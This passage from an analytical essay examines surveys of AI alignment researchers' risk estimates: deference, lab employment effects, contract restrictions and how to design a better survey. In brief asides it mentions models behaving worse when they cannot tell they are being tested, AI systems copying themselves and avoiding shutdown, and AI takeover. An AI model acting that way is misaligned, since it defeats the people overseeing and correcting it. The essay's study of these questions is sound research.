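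| An important experiment turns out to be flawed | Most people wait to see how leading figures react | People who relied on the experiment change their estimates at once |
| Researchers read the same papers but have little contact with the field's leaders | Their estimates differ from the rest of the field's | Their estimates are similar to the rest of the field's |
| An influential forecast contains an unusual mistake | Many estimates contain the effects of the mistake | Estimates that people made by other methods don't |
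| Researchers learn what their colleagues really believe | Their own estimates move towards the true average | Their own estimates barely change |

A shared unusual mistake would probably be the most convincing evidence of deference, just as the same bizarre wrong answer in two exam papers suggests copying more strongly than the same correct answer. Evidence from researchers who have little contact with the leaders is harder to interpret, because they may also differ in training or may have avoided the field because they found its arguments weak.

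Cotra's change of mind shows how difficult such a test would be. When she announced that she was deferring to Greenblatt, she also said that her timelines had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI agents had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. Her followers could see the same benchmark results, so if their timelines became shorter too, they might have been following her or the benchmarks. To tell which, one would need to know when each person changed their estimate and whether they had seen the results by then. Clarke's survey can't provide a baseline, because he asked people whom they followed but not what their timelines were.

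## Judging what working at an AI lab does to the answers

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, give their staff early access to results like the ones that changed Cotra's mind. They also pay them and sometimes restrict what they may say in public. So when lab employees answer differently from other researchers, they may know something the others don't, or their job may be influencing what they believe or say.

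### Risk estimates by employer

The two-question survey of May 2021 appears to be the only survey of alignment researchers with a published breakdown of risk estimates by organisation. Bensinger posted the breakdown in the forum discussion of the results, and it covers only the second question, which is about misalignment.

| Employer | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
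| Any other named employer, including OpenAI | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI alone | Some of the 22 above | 21% | 26% |
| None named | 17 | 45% | 35% |

The most pessimistic group worked at MIRI, an independent research institute, not at an AI lab. Its five answers had a mean of 80% and a median of 70%, so the two highest must average at least 95% and the lowest can't be below 60%. All five people therefore put the risk above 50%, but five is a small sample.

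OpenAI, the only lab with its own row, has a lower mean than the whole group of 22 but the same median. This is weak evidence that working at a lab makes people less worried, because the group is small and some of the most worried staff may already have left. According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, the researchers who founded Anthropic left OpenAI because it wasn't safety-conscious enough. They left only months before the survey. If they were more worried than the colleagues who stayed, their departure lowered OpenAI's average without anyone changing their mind. Bensinger also contacted former OpenAI staff, but the breakdown has no row for them.

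### How much the mix of employers can explain

The mean in Bensinger's two-question survey was 17 points higher than in the scenarios survey nine months earlier. Wording may explain some of the gap, but MIRI staff also made up a larger share of the people who named an employer, at 5 of 27 (19%) in Bensinger's survey and 1 of 43 (2%) in the scenarios survey.

To see how much this matters, we can reweight Bensinger's results. The 27 people who named an employer had a mean of

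(5 × 80% + 22 × 27.8%) / 27 ≈ 37.5%

If only 2% of them had worked at MIRI, and each group's mean had stayed the same, the result would have been

0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 27.8% ≈ 29%

The mean falls by about 9 points, which is half of the gap.

This calculation assumes that MIRI staff would have given the same answers in both surveys, and that the other respondents to each survey held the same views on average. The second assumption is doubtful because the scenarios survey didn't go to OpenAI or DeepMind but did go to several groups that Bensinger hadn't contacted, including AI Impacts and the Partnership on AI. Bensinger had expected these differences to matter more than MIRI's share.

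The calculation also leaves out the 17 people who named no employer. If none of them worked at MIRI, its staff made up only 11% of all 44 respondents, and reducing their weight to 2% would lower the overall mean by about 4 points. If five of the 17 worked at MIRI and gave 80% on average, like their colleagues, the other 12 would have a mean of about 30%, close to the 28% for people who named another employer. The reweighting would then lower the overall mean by about 11 points.

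That second case is quite plausible, since it would explain why the 17 gave higher answers than the 22. It would also mean that 10 of the 17 people at MIRI who received the survey had answered, a much higher rate than elsewhere. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* includes a check for this problem, but it covers only people who named their employer. The mix of employers could therefore account for anything from a quarter to nearly two thirds of the gap. The scenarios survey has a similar problem, because 32 of its 75 respondents didn't name an employer.

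### Four explanations for a difference

Even if a larger survey confirmed that lab staff give different answers, it wouldn't show why. The difference could have at least four explanations, all testable.

| Explanation | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People choose employers that fit their views | New hires differ from other researchers before their first day | New hires start out like other researchers and move away from them over several years |
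| Pay and loyalty shape what people believe | People's estimates change after they gain or sell a stake in the company, although they have learned nothing new | Staff with large shareholdings answer like colleagues who do the same work and own no shares |
| Lab staff see unpublished results | Outsiders move towards the staff's view once the company publishes the results | The difference is just as large after publication |
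| Contracts and reputation limit what people say | The same people give different answers with and without their names | Their answers are the same either way |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they may not all affect the answers in the same way. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has more reason to join a lab, while someone who thinks the labs are reckless has more reason to stay away. Former employees could help separate the explanations because they have seen unpublished results but no longer draw a salary, although some may still own shares or be bound by contracts with the lab.

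Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has filmed interviews with current and former lab employees. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, describes several of the interviews. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. If other employees feel the same way, those who stop believing their work does this will tend to leave, and nearly everyone who stays will believe it does, whether or not they are right. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her remarks because the lab pays her.

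Nanda put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%. The low end of Nanda's estimate isn't unusual, since the median machine-learning researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Palisade's interviews can't show what lab staff typically believe, because Palisade found people through its own contacts, interviewed a disproportionate number from safety teams, and had published only 12 of its 22 interviews when SMARTmania wrote about them.

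### Lab staff compared with academics

Two studies compare lab staff with other experts, though neither asked respondents for their p(doom). In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts whether companies trying to build AGI should do each of 50 things, such as letting outsiders audit their models. Respondents rated each from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Of the 92 experts invited, 51 answered, including 25 from labs.

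| | Labs | Academia | Think tanks and nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all statements | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Labs should scrutinise one another | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Labs should notify a government body before deploying powerful models | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Lab staff supported safety practices most strongly, but they were partly approving of their own employers' policies, because Schuett and colleagues took some of the statements from what labs were already doing or planning.

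The difference in overall averages is also less certain than it looks. Schuett and colleagues call it statistically significant, but their test seems to have counted every rating as a separate observation. The test statistic for labs against academia is 325,295, while comparing one average per person, 25 people against 13, couldn't give more than 325 (25 × 13). One person's ratings aren't independent evidence, because someone who tends to tick "strongly agree" may do so dozens of times.

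Lab staff were less enthusiastic than others about notifying governments, and about pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities (1.4, compared with 1.9 for everyone else). Both measures would somewhat limit their employers' freedom, so loyalty could explain the pattern. Lab staff might also know more about how hard these measures would be to carry out. The pattern could also be chance, since none of the differences on individual statements was significant, and anyone who looks through 50 statements is likely to find some pattern. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask respondents for their reasons.

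For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. The 25 were seven researchers at frontier labs, four who used to work at one, nine academics and five others. The interviews covered the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate and eventually no longer need people.

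Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Twenty of the 25 interviewees called this automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and those who worried least were largely academics. So lab staff seemed more worried than academics in 2025, although OpenAI's staff had seemed slightly less worried than other alignment researchers in 2021. These results are compatible because worry about AI draws people into alignment research but not into academic machine learning, so lab staff could easily be more worried than academics and less worried than other alignment researchers.

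The interviewees suggested causes that match all four explanations. Lab researchers said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join labs. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do, because they depend on investors. This suggests that pay and loyalty could make staff expect faster progress as well as less danger. A former lab researcher thought first-hand experience mattered most, because people inside the labs had seen successive arguments against rapid progress turn out to be wrong.

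The academics, on the other hand, seemed to hold back out of concern for their reputations. One PhD student said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion in academia risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Lab staff said their managers encourage such discussions. Adam Gleave told McLean that AI safety needs more voices independent of corporate interests, for example in academia. That would help with conflicts of interest, but academics seem to face pressures of their own, so their answers can't show what lab staff would believe if nobody paid them.

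The way Field and colleagues classified the interviews may have exaggerated the divide. They used Claude to classify each person's position on the main questions, and their published example prompt included the interviewee's type of employer. If an academic and a lab researcher made the same ambiguous remark, Claude could have classified the two differently because of assumptions about what each group believes. Repeating the classification without the employer information would take little effort and would show whether this happened.

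The gap in knowledge between staff and outsiders may also grow. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. If the first group is right, outsiders will see less and less of the evidence that lab staff use, and it will become harder to tell whether the staff are well informed or biased.

### What contracts stop people from saying

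Three of McLean's 17 interviewees complained that the AI safety community is too close to the leading AI companies. They worried that researchers at these companies may want their own employer to reach AGI first. The researchers' contracts also limit what they can say about their employer, in some cases for life.

OpenAI had one of the best-known restrictions. It required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. After the policy became public in May 2024, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate. The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed the policy.

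A similar clause came to light at Google DeepMind in October 2026. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes contracts in Britain that forbid staff from ever criticising the company, even after they leave. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. In new hires' contracts, the ban now ends with the job, but Google hasn't changed existing contracts.

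Laws give lab staff some protection. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both protect whistleblowers at AI companies, but The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against such laws, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. In Britain, a contract can't stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as revealing evidence of a crime or a danger to health and safety. Some companies have also improved their own rules. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative judged OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's.

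These protections probably make little difference to someone filling in a survey. Whistleblower laws mainly cover information about wrongdoing or danger, and a researcher's opinion that AI has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe hardly qualifies. But a contract that bans criticising Google doesn't clearly forbid that opinion either. Such contracts could distort the reasons researchers write in the comment box more than the probabilities they give. A researcher who answers 30% because their own company cuts corners might leave out that reason, or give a more general one about competition between companies.

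A clause can also affect people even if it is unenforceable. One Google DeepMind employee doubted that the lifetime ban would hold up in court, but thought it was meant to intimidate people.

### Speaking with and without a name

In July 2026, employees of several frontier labs signed a public statement calling for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a 28 July copy of the signatory list, lists 1,134 people, 267 of whom (24%) signed anonymously. By September, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 signatories.

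Up to a quarter of the signatories might not have signed if the organisers had required names, which supports the idea that contracts and reputation keep some people quiet. But the other 867 gave their names, including senior researchers, so lab staff can evidently call for slower development publicly. It may help that the statement was about the whole industry and not one employer. Anthropic had 533 signatories and Google 191, but these numbers don't show how common the opinion is, because a petition doesn't count people who read it and disagreed, and the companies differ greatly in size.

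Staff may be franker in private. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes a message that an Anthropic employee sent to colleagues afterwards: "It's what we've all been saying". This is some evidence that staff had been more worried than they said publicly, but "all" is one employee's description of a group chat. The article draws on a dozen employees at several companies, and people who talk to reporters about such worries are probably more worried than their colleagues.

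### Surveys of lab staff

Labs also survey their own employees, sometimes to help decide whether a model is safe to use. In early 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that the tests could no longer measure its limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. The company concluded that the model couldn't easily replace such researchers, and argued from this that the risk of its automating research was very low.

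In one respect, this is a better use of a survey than asking for p(doom). Anthropic's researchers could try the model on their own work and see where it failed, but they couldn't test a forecast of catastrophe that way. However, an employee who said the model could replace a researcher would have raised the estimated risk of their own company's product. The 16 also worked at the same company and probably discussed the model with each other, so their answers may amount to far fewer than 16 independent opinions. Anthropic could make such a survey more convincing by publishing the tasks that staff saw the model fail, so that outsiders could judge whether those failures matter.

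AIWI has designed an anonymous survey, run by outsiders, for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. It covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. The answers could provide direct evidence on whether contracts and reputation keep people quiet. They would be less useful for estimating how many employees have concerns, because employees with concerns have more reason to answer a survey from a whistleblower organisation.

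AIWI has to protect respondents while making sure that they really work at a lab. It plans to include trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and to look for suspicious patterns in how people move through the form. These checks may put off some of the people it most wants to reach. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, and a nervous employee might notice the contradiction. AIWI also sensibly lets respondents leave out their employer, but if as many do so as in Bensinger's survey, it won't be able to say much about how the companies differ.

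## Designing a survey that records reasons

Finding out why alignment researchers hold their beliefs will probably require a new survey. Others have already tried many parts of the design. The most useful model is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in June 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. LEAP sends experts five or six questions about once a month and collects their reasons along with their forecasts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

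### Building the list and dividing it into groups

The cheapest way to find respondents is to post a link on a forum, which also reaches independent researchers who don't appear on any staff page. But the response rate is then unknown, as it was with AE Studio's post, and some respondents may be AI agents. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) measured how well AI agents could fill in a questionnaire written for humans. An open survey that pays for each response gives people a reason to use agents to fill it in.

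The alternative is to compile a list from paper authors, staff pages and training programmes. Author lists leave out lab staff who don't publish, staff pages leave out people without an employer, and programme lists include many beginners. The organiser should merge the lists and remove duplicates so that someone who appears on all three doesn't get three chances of an invitation.

Murphy and colleagues also let invitees recommend other people, which added 172 names. They then weighted the answers, counting some more than others so that the sample resembled the people they had set out to survey. They based the weights on their original list, without the recommended people, which kept well-connected invitees from changing whom the panel represented by recommending their friends.

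Before sending any invitations, the organiser should divide the list into strata: frontier labs, nonprofits, universities, government and independent researchers. An organiser who chose the strata after seeing the answers could try several versions and keep the one with the most striking result. Someone with two jobs could go in the stratum where they spend more of their time.

Suppose the list has 600 people, of whom 200 work at labs and 30 in government. If the organiser invites the same share of each group and 40% of those invited answer, only about seven government researchers will take part. Inviting all 30 would bring in about 12, but each of their answers should then count for less in the overall average. Murphy and colleagues gave their four professions equal weight, which here would make each government researcher on the list count for as much as nearly seven lab researchers.

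### How many answers the survey needs

Suppose the organiser wants to estimate the share of the 600 who put the risk of catastrophe above 25%, with a margin of 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a very large population, the number of answers required is

*n*₀ = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.07² = 196

The two factors of 0.5 represent an even split of opinion, which is the hardest case to measure. Because the list has only 600 names, the sample covers a large part of it, and a smaller number will do:

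*n* = 196 / (1 + 195/600) ≈ 148

At a response rate of 40%, that takes 370 invitations.

A response rate of 40% may be optimistic. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report that 20% of the 826 experts whose invitations they could track completed their survey. At that rate, inviting all 600 people would bring in 120 answers, and the margin of error would grow only to 8 points. Comparisons between groups would be less precise, since even with 148 answers the margin for lab researchers alone would be about 12 points.

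None of this protects against nonresponse bias. The formula assumes that respondents are a random sample, but people choose whether to answer. Suppose 40% of those invited are willing to answer, and 50% of them put the risk above 25%, compared with 30% of the unwilling. The true share is 38% (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30), but the survey will report about 50%. A larger sample would shrink the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

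Weighting can help if the organiser knows which invitees have a characteristic that affects who answers. Of the people Murphy and colleagues invited, 18% worked at leading AI labs and 14% had ties to effective altruism. Of those who responded, 8% worked at leading labs and 28% had ties to effective altruism. Weighting brought these shares to 16% and 12%, and the panel's overall forecasts barely changed. This suggests that the uneven response from those two groups had little effect on the forecasts, but weighting can't correct for characteristics nobody recorded. For example, worried lab employees might be less willing to answer than their calmer colleagues.

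The organiser can investigate this by following up a random sample of the people who didn't answer. Of the 222 nonrespondents, they might choose 40, phone them, offer more money and ask only two questions. If all 40 answered and 30% of them put the risk above 25%, the combined estimate would be 38%, with a margin of about 8 points. Some will refuse, and if ten of the 40 did, the organiser would have no information about roughly 15% of the people invited, compared with 60% before. Sending everyone another reminder is cheaper, but it mostly prompts replies from people who already meant to answer.

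### Anonymity in small groups

If the survey keeps no record of who answered, the organiser can't follow up with the people who didn't. It is better to have an outside organisation hold the key that links names to answers and destroy it on a date given in the invitation.

A breakdown by seniority and country could identify someone in a group of 12 government researchers, even with names removed. The organiser could promise never to publish a breakdown for fewer than ten people. But if all ten people in a group gave the same answer, publishing it would reveal what each of them said, so the promise has to cover that case too.

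Respondents are harder to keep anonymous when their written reasons are published. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* changed all quotations to American English so that British spelling couldn't identify anyone. Survey organisers could also show respondents the exact wording before publication and let them object.

Some participants want credit. *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey of experts on whether computers might have minds, thanks 26 participants by name, with their consent, and leaves the others anonymous. Saeri and colleagues made many of their participants co-authors while keeping individual answers anonymous. Naming participants probably helps recruitment, but someone whose contract limits what they can say about their employer may not want to be named at all.

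### Testing the questions

Saeri and colleagues asked six experts to think aloud while they tried a scale for rating harm. The draft scale counted a loss of more than $10 billion as catastrophic. The trial showed this was too low, since some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion.

One of LEAP's questions shows how a survey question can be misread. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who thought rapid progress was 20% likely, and expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% if it didn't, would correctly answer 26%. The team corrected the report after readers pointed out the problem, but nobody knows how many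 respondents had misread the question in the same way.

Since wording can change the answers a lot, the survey should give two versions of its main question to random halves of the sample. With 74 people in each half, and answers as spread out as those at the 2026 summit, it would usually detect a difference of 11 points or more. It would often miss small differences, but it could show whether "existential catastrophe" gets lower answers than "drastically less valuable". That difference in wording might explain much of the 17-point gap between the two older surveys. Murphy says LEAP includes its own tests of framing.

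Respondents should write down their reason before they see any list of reasons, because a list may remind them of arguments that did not influence their answer. The survey could ask a random half of respondents for their reason before their probability, to test whether explaining a belief changes it.

### A model questionnaire

The items below concern the belief that AI systems acting against the intentions of the people who deployed them will permanently take control of the world from humanity before 2100.

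1. Using only evidence and arguments you have examined yourself, how likely is this? (You can also answer "I have no view of my own" or "I don't think a probability makes sense here".)
2. Now take other people's opinions into account as well. How likely is it?
3. What is the single strongest reason for your answer to question 2? Trusting someone else's judgement is a perfectly good reason.
4. Where did you learn this? Please name the person, paper, talk or experiment.
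5. How closely have you examined that source? (Not at all; I know a summary; I have read or watched all of it; I have checked its main steps or data.)
6. What could you observe in the next five years that would raise or lower your answer to question 2 by half? How likely are you to observe it?

After these items, respondents can tick reasons on a list, which makes the reasons easier to count. On the last page, survey designers can ask respondents whether they used AI to write any of their answers and tell them that an honest answer won't affect their payment, as *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* did.

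The extra options in the first item separate people who are unsure from people who hold an intermediate view. CaML couldn't tell these groups apart in its polls, because a vote in the centre of the scale could come from either.

Here is how two invented alignment researchers, Farah and Owen, might fill it in:

| Item | Farah | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Own view | 35% | 5% |
| 2. With other people's opinions | 20% | 20% |
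| 3. Strongest reason | "The models I test behave worse when they can't tell that it's a test" | "Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more power" |
| 4. Source | Her own experiments | A colleague's talk |
| 5. Examined | Has checked the data | Knows a summary |
| 6. Observation | Two outside teams repeat the tests on newer models and find no difference: down to 10% (30% likely) | The two people he trusts most on this halve their own estimates: down to 10% (10% likely) |

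On most existing questionnaires, Farah and Owen would both have answered 20% and seemed to agree. But Farah's own view is 35% and Owen's is 5%, and both moved to 20% because of other people's opinions. A survey that asked only for inside views and published the average would also have hidden their disagreement, because the average of 35% and 5% is 20%.

Someone who coded only the written reasons would class Owen's as an argument. The next two items show that he heard the argument in a talk and hasn't examined it closely, so his 20% adds little evidence for it. A funder could also learn that funding a repeat of Farah's tests might change her mind, but would change Owen's only if it first changed the minds of the two people he trusts. If Farah is one of them, both answers are partly based on her experiments.

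The last item also helps check whether a respondent's numbers are consistent. If Farah thinks there is a 30% chance that a result will lower her estimate to 10%, then not seeing that result should raise it to about 24%, because her possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average her current 20%. If she says that not seeing it wouldn't change her estimate, she has probably misjudged one of the numbers.

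Farah and Owen may be wrong about what caused their beliefs, but a later survey can test the reasons they gave. If two teams publish the results Farah described and she stays at 20%, her stated reason mattered less to her than she thought.

### What earlier searches for cruxes found

The most thorough attempt to find out what would change people's minds about AI risk is a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 and published in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other people in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

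Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They also proposed cruxes. Most were events that could happen by 2030, and learning whether they had would change the participants' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

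The worried participants' median estimate fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the other group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Not all of this small change was due to the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk.

The best crux for narrowing the groups' disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic by roughly 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

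The cruxes may still have been important to individuals, because an event can change two people's minds without bringing them closer together on average. Suppose a worried person at 25% and a sceptic at 1% agree that some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, they will move to 45% and 3%, a gap of 42 points. If it doesn't, they will move to 20% and 0.5%, a gap of 19.5 points. Weighted by probability, the average gap is 24 points, the same as it is now.

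People can generally expect their views to move closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is. Whoever was wrong about the event then has to change their mind more. This is why the sixth item of the questionnaire asks how likely the observation is. An organiser could collect the observations that respondents propose and ask everyone how likely each one is. The most useful cruxes would be those for which worried and less worried researchers give very different answers.

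The two groups also had different cruxes. The worried participants' best cruxes tended to concern alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Experiments that answered one group's questions would often not have changed the other group's views. Both groups, however, found it highly informative to know whether their peers would change their minds, so Owen's answer to the sixth item would have been quite normal.

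Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years.

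Alignment researchers disagree less than these two groups did, so the share of their disagreement that their cruxes explain might be higher or lower than 5%. Nobody has repeated the exercise with alignment researchers.

### Panels that publish their reasons

LEAP doesn't have a separate group for alignment researchers, but it shows what written reasons can add to the numbers. In its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, LEAP asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progress was rapid up to 2030, and a 2% chance if it was slow.

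People with high and low estimates agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because it would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how large a disaster would get. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and persuade governments to act. A survey of alignment researchers could ask them to predict how governments will respond to the next serious accident, and those predictions could later be checked against what governments do.

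LEAP also includes forecasting questions that can later be checked against results, so researchers can measure how far experts share the same errors. In 2025 its median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030, and only 23% expected a score of 90% or more. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in October 2026 that models had reached 94% by September, so roughly three quarters of the panel had been too cautious. A new survey of alignment researchers should include several questions like this.

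Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. They questioned 272 AI experts in three monthly rounds in late 2025, and 79% completed all three. The method lets experts correct misread definitions and consider arguments without knowing how famous the author is. But the answers are no longer independent after the first round, so anyone studying deference needs to keep the first-round answers separate.

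Another option is to survey the same people again after a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that repeated surveys of one panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise. Repeated surveys of alignment researchers could also show whether the observations they had said would change their answers actually did.

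### Costs and objections

Writing out reasons takes time. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each LEAP survey, and the number who completed the survey fell by 23% from the first to the second, even though LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year. At the same rate per survey, 148 responses would cost about $25,000. The busiest people may still refuse, and their reasons may matter most.

A survey could save time by giving each respondent the full set of items for only one of three beliefs, chosen at random, and asking only for a probability on the other two. With 148 respondents, this would yield about 49 complete sets of reasons for each belief.

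People may also give flattering answers to the items on deference, or not answer them at all. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* had spent a year asking people whom they deferred to and mostly got no reply. Telling respondents that trust is a good reason to believe something may help, but some will still claim to have examined a paper they only skimmed.

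Another commenter suggested an experiment that doesn't depend on respondents being honest about themselves. The survey would ask for a probability, show respondents one given by an expert on the subject, an expert on something else or a member of the public, and then ask again. If respondents moved much further towards the subject expert's answer than towards the others, they would be giving weight to expertise. The experiment would have to come at the very end of the survey, so that the probability shown couldn't influence the other answers.

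Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such probabilities present speculation as measurement. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that probabilities hold people accountable, because others can check who predicts AI progress well. This is a good defence of forecasts that can soon be checked, and Narayanan himself co-wrote the LEAP paper. It is a weaker defence of a probability of extinction by 2100, because people who predict benchmark results well may not predict catastrophes well.

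*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the narrower objection that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance, and that a single probability can't show how much ignorance there is. The paper's example is a die on which one side definitely has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere from 1/6 to 4/6. A survey could ask for a similar range. This would distinguish a researcher who answers 2% to 60% from one who answers 18% to 22%, although both might write 20% if asked for a single number. Respondents would need careful instructions, because many would read the range as an ordinary confidence interval.

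Both objections apply more to a survey that measures the risk than to one that records what researchers believe. Someone who rejects such probabilities can still answer most of the model questionnaire if its third and sixth items also accept answers in words. They might say that takeover is a serious danger, explain why, and name an experiment that would reassure them.
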